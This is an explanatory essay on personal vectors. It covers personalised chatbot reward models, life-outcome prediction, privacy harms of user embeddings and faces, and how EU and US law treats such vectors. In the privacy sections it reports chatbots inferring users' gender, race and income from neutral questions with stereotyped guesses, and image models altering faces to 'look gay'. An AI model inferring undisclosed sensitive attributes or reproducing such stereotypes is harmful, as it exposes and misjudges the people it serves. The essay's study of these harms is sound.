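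Studies of real people are scarcer. Bose and colleagues used 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. With 150 examples from each worker in the training group, LoRe was right 66.5 per cent of the time and a shared reward 63.7 per cent. The comparison is fair because both rewards were fitted to the same workers' choices, but Eldagla and colleagues did not repeat it. LoRe's lead fell from 5.6 points with 100 examples per worker to 2.8 with 150, because the shared reward gained more from the extra data. The gap might narrow further with more.

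Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, each of whom compared 30 pairs of answers. The researchers used the first 15 comparisons to fit the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between an answer by GPT-4o and a version of it rewritten to suit those weights. Volunteers preferred the rewritten version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 57 to 77 per cent). But no volunteer saw an answer rewritten to suit somebody else. If most volunteers liked shorter answers, another person's weights might have worked just as well. The researchers also tested their method on PRISM's participants and prompts. Because those participants had not judged the same responses as one another, the researchers used language models to supply the overlapping judgements.

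*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that, with one base model, adding user profiles improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject area. The largest gain was 7.4 points. Each area has 763 to 1,074 pairs, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of roughly three points, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

| Study | Whose choices | Compared with | Result for personal weights |
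|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 2,000 simulated users | A shared reward | 3 to 7 points better |
| Barreto and colleagues | 500 simulated users | A shared reward | Better, at about 70% |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated users | The same model before adapting | 2.5 points better |
| Bose and colleagues | 40 real workers | A shared reward | 3 to 6 points better |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 real volunteers | GPT-4o's usual answer | Preferred 67% of the time |
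| Eldagla and colleagues | 60 real users, new to the model | A shared reward | No better |

The conflict is smaller than the headline results suggest. The simulated users probably disagree more sharply and more consistently than real people do. The volunteers' preference for rewritten answers may reflect shared tastes, and fitting a reward to shared tastes also raised accuracy by nearly three points in Eldagla and colleagues' study. The main remaining evidence that a real person's own weights beat a shared reward comes from only 40 Reddit workers.

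### Twelve jokes and a hundred pairs

The choice of test items also affects how personal a prediction looks. In Yeomans and colleagues' joke experiment, which Greene and Shmueli criticise for its pre-selected list of 12 jokes, the recommender beat friends and spouses by comparing a person's ratings with other people's ratings of the same jokes. It could not have scored a joke that nobody had rated, whereas a husband can guess whether his wife will laugh at a new joke. The short list therefore removed the part of the task at which the husband has an advantage.

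The measured benefit of personal rewards also depends on which pairs of chatbot responses a researcher chooses to test. Suppose that people all agree on 90 of a hundred pairs and split evenly on the other 10. The best possible shared reward predicts every choice on the 90 and half the choices on the 10, so it scores 95 per cent, while perfect personal rewards score 100. If the researcher tests only the 10 contested pairs, the same rewards score 50 and 100 per cent, and the measured benefit rises from 5 percentage points to 50.

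Barreto and colleagues made a similar selection in an experiment that used whole reward models in place of users. They kept only the examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, because the models otherwise agreed too often for personal weights to matter. This is a sensible way to study disagreement, but a company can't infer from the resulting gain how often its customers would notice a difference.

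If one response in most test pairs is simply better written, average accuracy hardly depends on personal taste and can hide the benefit of a personal vector. If several people judged each pair, researchers could report accuracy separately for the pairs that divide people, and could detect a personal vector that helps only with those.

### From choices to whole lives

Predicting how a person's life will go is harder than predicting which of two texts they will choose. The person's vector is a record of years of answers or events, and the simple alternative is a rule based on a few facts that many people share. Comparing the two still tests whether the detail in one person's record improves the prediction.

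The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used an American study that had followed children in large cities since their birth between 1998 and 2000. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of research on prediction, 160 teams received data from birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. The organisers measured success as

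R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than the average. The best models reached about 0.2 for several outcomes. At that level, the typical error is still √0.8, or 89 per cent, of what it would be if the team had guessed the average for everybody. The best entries only modestly beat a regression that used four variables chosen by an expert.

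In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, in case the original six had been an unlucky choice. The outcomes ranged from whether a teenager had taken honours courses to how often they ate breakfast. The researchers started with more than 15,000 features and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. With so many models, one will do well on any given set of families by luck, so they chose the best model on one part of the data and measured its accuracy on another.

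Most outcomes were hard to predict, though some were much easier than others. Even for the easiest, the elaborate procedure was usually little better than a very simple one. The study used data on only 2,121 families, half the sample, and set the other half aside for a final check. It also limited each model to 50 features. A larger sample, or a model that learned its own representation of a childhood, might do better.

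*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a transformer trained on work and health records from Denmark's population registers. It processes the events in a person's life much as a language model processes words, and turns the sequence into a vector for that person. *LifeSentence* (2026) says the training data covered six million people, and credits life2vec with showing that the order of events helps predict mortality and other outcomes. But the 2023 paper found that performance didn't appear to depend on the length of a person's record, which suggests that the model didn't need a detailed history to tell one person from another.

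### Who had a child

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch data challenge that tested life2vec against simpler methods. Teams used data up to 2020 to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used registers covering about six million people. Others used a survey of 1,382 people, which also asked about values, relationships and plans for children.

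The challenge scored models by F1, which is twice the product of recall and precision divided by their sum. Recall is the share of actual parents that the model identified, and precision is the share of its predicted parents who did have a child. The best register model had a recall of 64 per cent and a precision of 55 per cent, so its F1 was 2 × 0.64 × 0.55 / (0.64 + 0.55), or 0.59.

| Model | F1 with registers | F1 with survey |
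|---|---|---|
| A few facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| The person's stated intention to have children | – | 0.64 |
| life2vec, adapted to this task | 0.57 | – |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

Individual detail clearly helped in this challenge, since the best models scored about three times as high as the model that used a few basic facts. But learned vectors had no advantage. Ensembles of decision trees, an established method, scored best in both parts of the challenge, and a fine-tuned language model scored 0.57, the same as life2vec.

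The most useful information in the survey was people's stated intentions. A model using only that variable beat 62 per cent of the survey-based entries, and two of the strongest entries did much worse when Sivak and colleagues removed it. The registers contain no comparable variable. The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample, but when both of the best models predicted the same people, the register model had the larger error despite its four million training records. This supports Greene and Shmueli's complaint that a record of behaviour omits people's reasons and goals, and the evidence comes from predictive accuracy, the engineers' own test.

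Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well any model could do. They simulated people whose births depended only on their age, partnership, intentions and luck. Luck determined the month in which a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth and whether contraception failed. A model fitted to these simulated people reached an F1 of 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the kind of data and on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. Real models fall well short of these scores, so luck in reproduction can't explain most of their errors. The estimate leaves out other kinds of luck, such as a redundancy or a chance meeting, so the true limit may be lower. The estimate doesn't support Birhane's stronger claim that people are unpredictable in principle.

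*Predictability of Complex Systems* attributes the poor results more to the data and the processes behind them than to the models, because years pass between the last measurement and the outcome and nobody records the shocks in between. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to calling any outcome unpredictable without specifying the information used to predict it. It argues that an outcome that is hard to predict today may become trivial to predict, and points to newer sources such as administrative records and essays that children wrote about their lives. The survey question about intentions shows how much one new piece of information can affect how well we predict an outcome.

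*LifeSentence* reports more success with learned representations. Its model, trained on data from about 65,000 people, beat traditional models across a set of 18 tasks. It builds on language models, which have already learned from other text, whereas life2vec learned from the registers alone. However, the fine-tuned language model in the Dutch challenge did not beat the decision trees, so this advantage may depend on the task or on how strong the competing models are.

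### Three ways to find nothing

A personal vector can fail to improve predictions because there is too little data to fit it, because it represents the person badly, or because the person has no stable preference to represent. The evidence so far is relevant to all three explanations, but it does not show which applies to chatbot preferences.

Too little data is the easiest explanation to check, because one can add data and see whether accuracy improves. In the Dutch registers, the best model scored 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey and 0.59 when trained on everyone, with only marginal gains beyond about 100,000 people. Adding more people of the same kind, described by the same variables, would probably help little. For chatbot preferences, a personal vector needs more answers from the same person. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain even for people with 250 pairs, which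 counts against a shortage of data, though a faint preference might need thousands of pairs.

The problem could still be in the representation. Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to two sets of features, one learned with information about who had made each choice and one learned without it. For the same simulated users, the first set gave large gains and the second gave none. Eldagla and colleagues learned their shared directions from labelled users, but they used fixed vectors from a reward model trained to give everyone the same scores. Those vectors may have lost much of the information about how people's tastes differ. The control with PRISM could not detect such a loss because the researchers planted the preference directly in the vectors, after the information would have been lost.

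The remaining possibility is that a person's choices vary from day to day about as much as choices vary from person to person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called a response only slightly better, their second judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models. Ten people are too few to support a general conclusion, but a fixed vector cannot predict a slight preference that reverses within three days.

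### Asking everybody twice

A larger repeated test could separate the three explanations. Researchers would ask several hundred people to choose between the same pairs of responses, then ask again a few weeks later, when most would have forgotten their first answers. They would then compare how often people's choices matched their own earlier ones and how often they matched a stranger's.

Suppose Ruth picks her favourite of two responses 80 per cent of the time. If she is asked twice, her answers will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and no model can predict her choices more than 80 per cent of the time. If everybody has the same favourites and is as consistent as Ruth, strangers' answers will also match 68 per cent of the time, and personal vectors can't improve the predictions. If people's favourites are split evenly, strangers' answers will match only half the time.

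The same reasoning gives a limit for real data. If people repeat a share r of their choices, the best possible accuracy is at most

(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

With r = 0.68, the estimated limit on accuracy is 80 per cent. The true limit is lower when people are certain about some pairs and undecided about others. An accuracy of 67 per cent would be well below the limit if r were 0.9, but close to it if r were 0.56.

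| What the test finds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People agree with themselves no more than with strangers | No stable individual preference |
| People agree more with themselves, and personal vectors keep improving as they answer more questions | Too little data |
| People agree more with themselves, but personal vectors stop improving well below the limit | The wrong representation |

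In the last case, the researchers should refit the personal weights on features learned from the original text, with each user identified. Better predictions would confirm that the old features were at fault. The researchers should also test the method on invented users with progressively weaker preferences about wording, such as a slight preference for answers with fewer adverbs. Real preferences weaker than the faintest one the method recovers could go unnoticed.

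This test doesn't work for lives, because a person lives from age nine to fifteen only once. Researchers have to estimate the role of chance from other evidence, as Sivak and colleagues did with conception. They can still test the other two explanations by separately enlarging the sample and adding a question. In the Dutch data, one question about people's plans improved prediction more than millions of extra records did.

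## What the use of such vectors does to people, and what the law says

A company that acts on a person's vector can harm them whether it predicts them well or poorly, though in different ways. Suppose Ruth is thinking of leaving her husband and has told nobody. If a film service works this out from her viewing and fills the family's screen with films about divorce, the harm comes from her vector's accuracy. Omar, who has always repaid his loans, is turned down by a lender because his vector is close to those of people who didn't. If the lender had the wrong salary on file, he could ask for a correction, but none of the numbers in his vector is a statement about him that he could show to be false.

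### Attributes that people never disclosed

The best-known demonstration of the first harm used Facebook likes. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied more than 58,000 volunteers who shared their likes, demographic details and psychological test results. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, they reduced a table of 55,000 likes to 100 numbers per person, using a method related to the one that factorised the film table, and predicted the volunteers' attributes from those numbers. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly identified which was which in 88 per cent of cases. The figure was 95 per cent for African Americans and white Americans, and 85 per cent for Democrats and Republicans.

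Scores on pairs don't show how many people a company would mislabel. A model that gets 88 per cent of pairs right might, at a suitable threshold, classify about 80 per cent of each group correctly. If one man in twenty is gay, then out of 1,000 men it would correctly flag 40 of the 50 gay men and wrongly flag 190 of the other 950. More than four fifths of the men on the list would be straight, but it would still expose most of the gay men, and it would endanger both groups in places where gay men are persecuted.

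Personality is harder to predict. Two meta-analyses described in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 between Big Five traits and the traces people leave on social media, so the traces account for about a tenth to a sixth of the variation.

Chatbots can guess personal attributes with no such record to work from. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 language models 212 questions with no clues about the person asking, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the person's gender, race, income, education and whether they lived in a city. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most guesses described a white, well-educated, well-off city dweller, usually a man, though one answer to the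 cruise question picked a woman on the grounds that women like to plan their holidays.

The prompt told the models to reason step by step towards a guess, so these rates don't show how often a chatbot guesses when nobody asks it to. Panda and colleagues tried to find out by comparing ordinary answers with answers written for a man and for a woman. When GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed that a man was asking, its ordinary answer was slightly closer to the man's version, at an average distance of 0.93, compared with 0.96 from the woman's version. But a stereotype about the topic could produce the same gap without any guess about the user. If a model treats car repair as a male subject, telling it that a man is asking will change its answer less than telling it that a woman is. Holmov and colleagues' edits to user vectors are more direct evidence that a guess can affect an answer, though mostly to multiple-choice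 questions. An instruction to abstain removed most of the guesses in the audit and is an easy precaution, but it would not show whether the model had stopped inferring the attribute or only stopped reporting it.

### Personality from a photograph

Face vectors are a more contentious source of guesses, because people can't easily avoid showing their faces. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) ran photographs of about 96,000 business school graduates, mainly from LinkedIn, through a neural network that estimates the Big Five traits. An earlier team had trained the network on volunteers' photographs and personality questionnaires. In that team's tests, the correlations between the network's scores and the volunteers' answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, so the scores accounted for at most 13 per cent of the variation in the answers.

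The scores still predicted pay. Guenzel and colleagues combined the five traits into a measure of how "desirable" a personality was for earnings. Men in the top fifth earned 8.4 per cent more in their first job than men in the bottom fifth, and the gap among women was 11.8 per cent. Adjusting for race, attractiveness, business school, smiling and other factors reduced the gaps to 4.3 and 4.7 per cent. The pay figures are estimates, which a data company calculates from details such as employer, position and location. Most of the variation in careers remained unexplained.

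A link with pay doesn't show that the network measures personality. If employers favour a certain kind of face, a network that detects it will predict salaries even if it doesn't measure character. Guenzel and colleagues allow for this explanation and several others, including genes and hormones that might affect both face and personality, and leave the mechanism to other researchers. In the 2026 version of the paper, they warn that the growing use of such tools in hiring raises concerns about statistical discrimination and individual autonomy.

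Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, go further and call this kind of research a revival of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the face. They accept that the classifiers find real patterns, but object that none of the studies they review, including the one behind Guenzel and colleagues' network, establishes what those patterns measure. One of the studies claimed to recognise autism, but they judged that the people in all the sample images in its autism category had chromosomal disorders, so the program had probably learned to recognise those disorders.

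This objection is convincing against any claim that the bone structure of a face reveals character. It has less force against an employer who says that only the prediction matters, since a careful person may well choose a tidier photograph. But applicants can change their photographs once they learn what the program scores highly, which is a practical problem for that employer. In *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, a writer for the McGill Office for Science and Society tried a face-reading app twice in the same clothes and lighting. The app likened him to a bear when he kept a straight face and to a horse when he smiled.

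The labels can have even less to do with the person. In *Knowing You at First Glance*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort faces into the 16 Myers-Briggs types, a popular scheme for classifying personality. It matched the label for 57 of 216 people (26 per cent), compared with 48 for the best rival network. The labels came from votes on a website where users decide what type a person seems to be. Most of the pictures came from collections of celebrities' faces, so voters may have been judging a film role or an interview. The paper says that it studies apparent personality, and it proposes the method for robots that need a first impression of a stranger. Such a robot would start by treating people according to other people's prejudices about faces like theirs.

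An image model that refuses to guess whether someone is gay can still reproduce stereotypes about how gay people look. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) found that image models from Google and OpenAI consistently refused to identify whether a person in a photograph was gay. When asked to alter computer-generated faces to "look gay" or "look straight", Google's model almost always complied and OpenAI's usually did. Separate classifiers could tell the two sets of altered faces apart 83 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The result concerns the models' stereotypes and is not evidence of what gay people look like.

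### Text recovered from a stored vector

Many companies store embeddings of messages and documents so that programs can search them, and some treat the embeddings as safer to keep than the text. Morris and colleagues (2023) undermined that assumption in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. In their strongest result, they recovered 92 per cent of texts exactly from the embeddings alone. Each text was 32 tokens long, or about two ordinary sentences.

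*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) largely replicated the results and also recovered some passwords, even though passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture. Recovery became less reliable as the length of the texts changed. Adding random noise to the vectors or storing their numbers less precisely also reduced recovery, and the less precise vectors still worked well for search. However, *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) recovered much more text from noisy embeddings than the original method could, so adding noise does not guarantee privacy.

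Newer commercial embeddings are also vulnerable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested requests of 60 to 80 characters and ignored capitalization when comparing texts.

| Embedding model | Health-related requests recovered exactly | General requests recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
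| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health-related requests were questions to a chatbot, not medical records. Many probably shared stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which would make them easier to recover. A reconstruction that fails because of one wrong word can still do harm, since it may name the illness.

These studies used vectors of single short texts. A user vector that averages two hundred films probably contains too little information about each film for anyone to recover the list, though none of the studies tested this. The risk is greatest for services that keep a separate vector for every message, note or search.

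### When recommendations change the record

A recommender learns from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations influenced. In the earlier example, Ruth likes war films and comedies equally but plays the top title four times in five. If her last ten films happened to be six war films and four comedies, her vector of shares is (0.6, 0.4), so the service puts a war film at the top of the screen. Her next ten films will be about eight war films and two comedies, which will move her vector to about (0.8, 0.2). Her taste hasn't changed, but the service now has what looks like stronger evidence that she prefers war films.

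The same could happen with faces. If firms began to hire based on a personality score computed from photographs, people with high scores would get better jobs, and a later study would find that the score predicted careers better than before.

Evidence for such effects is uneven. The live test at Pinterest, in which engineers altered the mix of Pins, showed that recommendations change what people click, and therefore the vectors built from those clicks. Showing that recommendations change what people want or believe is much harder. Greene and Shmueli write that Instagram shapes the desires and self-conceptions of millions of people every day, and that personalisation can shift political opinion across a society, but they offer no test of either claim. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, an article on recommender systems and EU law, holds that combining behaviourism, machine learning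 and nudging "will not deliver what it promises while nevertheless creating havoc". If that is right, these systems could do damage by misjudging people as well as by persuading them.

A good test would randomly assign people to different recommendations for months and then ask about their tastes somewhere the service could not influence the answers. Click records from the service can't settle the question because, in the example, they would look the same whether or not Ruth had come to prefer war films.

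### When a vector is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A user vector stored under a person's account number meets this definition, even if it doesn't contain their name. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that personal data can include opinions and assessments as well as facts, so an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data.

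The same vector can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the court held that coded data may be personal for the organisation that can link them to people, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. If the film service sends a contractor Ruth's vector without her account number, the law may therefore not apply to the contractor. However, the embedding of a message that includes a name and address could identify its author to anyone able to reconstruct the text.

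Once a vector is personal data, the person has several rights, which fit a list of learned numbers with varying success.

| Right under the GDPR | What a person can demand | Difficulty with a vector |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the data, and an explanation of significant automated decisions | The numbers mean nothing to the person |
| Objection | An end to profiling for direct marketing, and in some other cases | The person may not know that the profiling happens |
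| Limits on automated decisions | In many cases, a human review of a decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Most recommendations are not serious enough |
| Rectification | Correction of inaccurate data | No single number is true or false |

The court has strengthened two of these. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The rule therefore covers the credit agency even though the lender makes the final choice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, how it used their data to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. Omar would have a right to such an explanation if the lender's program alone had turned him down.

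Rectification is the hardest right to apply. Greene and Shmueli value it because it gives people a say in the facts others use to judge and classify them. Omar can have a wrong salary or birth date corrected, and he can contest a label such as "likely to default" if the lender has stored one. But rotating all the vectors in a model changes every number without changing any prediction, so he can't show that his seventh number should be higher. A company could also argue that the vector accurately records what its model computed. The court accepted a similar point in *Nowak*, where it said that exam candidates can't use this right to correct wrong answers afterward, because the answers accurately record what they knew that day.

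Omar's best reply is that accuracy depends on what the data are for. The court applied that principle in *Deldits* (2025), when it held that the Hungarian authorities could not insist on proof of surgery from a transgender refugee who asked them to correct the gender in their register. A lender keeps Omar's vector to judge whether he will repay, so his record of repayment is relevant evidence that the vector is wrong. None of these cases involved a learned vector, and a court might let the lender change its decision about Omar without changing the numbers in his vector.

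### Sensitive guesses and faces

The GDPR bars companies from processing data that reveal matters such as health, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless they have explicit consent or another specific exemption applies. The Court of Justice has extended this ban to inferences. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian law required officials to publish their partners' names, and the court held that a name from which readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation was sensitive data. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), it added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it applied the ban to customers' orders from an online pharmacy, even though the medicines were only probably for the customers themselves.

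This line of cases suits the harms described above, because it protects the 190 straight men on the invented list as well as the 40 gay ones. But Likes predicted sexual orientation in 2013, so somebody could probably extract a sensitive attribute from almost any detailed user vector. If that possibility were enough to bring a vector under these rulings, most personalisation would need explicit consent. The court has been dealing with information that reveals something to a reader, whereas a vector reveals it only after someone trains a classifier.

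Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work. It would cover a program that guessed sexual orientation from a face, but not one that guessed it from Facebook likes, which aren't biometric data. The ban also doesn't cover inferring personality, so an employer who scored applicants' faces for conscientiousness would instead come under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules apply to most recruitment software and require measures such as documentation and human oversight.

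Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to get written consent before it collects a scan of somebody's face geometry, whatever it hopes to infer from the scan. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. But the law covers only data that can identify a person. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law didn't cover the strings of numbers that Facebook had computed from the faces of people who had no account, because the numbers couldn't identify those people.

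In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would specify in the GDPR that information is not personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. This would give companies firmer grounds for treating vectors without names as outside the GDPR, and in February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the change. Another change would make it easier to use automated decisions for contracts. The package would also postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, including those on recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the member states' governments can amend the proposals before adopting them, so employers and lenders need to check the adopted wording.

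### Profiles that people can read and edit

Several of these difficulties would be smaller if the profile were a written paragraph instead of a vector, as in the film recommender that Ramos and colleagues introduced in 2024. Ruth could read that she "enjoys war films", delete the phrase and write that she watched one to please her brother. She would have a definite statement to dispute, and a regulator could check whether the company had corrected it.

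Editing a user's written profile may not change what the system recommends to her. Mamie and van den Bergh, who found that profiles clustered by wording rather than by taste, also tested such edits. They replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime and mystery thrillers. The model's internal vector changed, but its predicted ratings rose by about the same amount for romance, action and crime, an average of 0.07 stars. Crime titles rose about four places in a list of 330, which could easily be chance. They conclude that users of this system control "how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended".

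They attribute the problem to training on star ratings, not to the use of plain language. They recommend training the model to rank titles a person chose above ones they ignored, which would require it to match the profile to the content. Nobody knows yet whether edits would then work as users expect.

Even a better system would still rely heavily on vectors. The model that predicts the ratings turns the paragraph into activations, and it may use "my husband and I" to infer a gender that the profile never mentions. It interprets Ruth's words based on how other people use them, which was Berry's worry about "solidarity". A company might also keep a behavioural vector and use both when it ranks films. If Ruth then deleted a sentence from her profile, the company would still be using the viewing history that produced it. A readable profile is also easier for other people to understand, so "Seems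 to be considering a divorce" on a shared account would expose Ruth more plainly than 128 numbers could.

A company that lets users edit their profiles could test whether the edits work and publish the results. It would make a typical edit, such as removing an interest, and report how far the recommendations moved in the requested direction compared with an edit that only rephrased the profile. For sensitive attributes, it would also check whether a classifier could still recover the deleted attribute from the vectors that remain in use.
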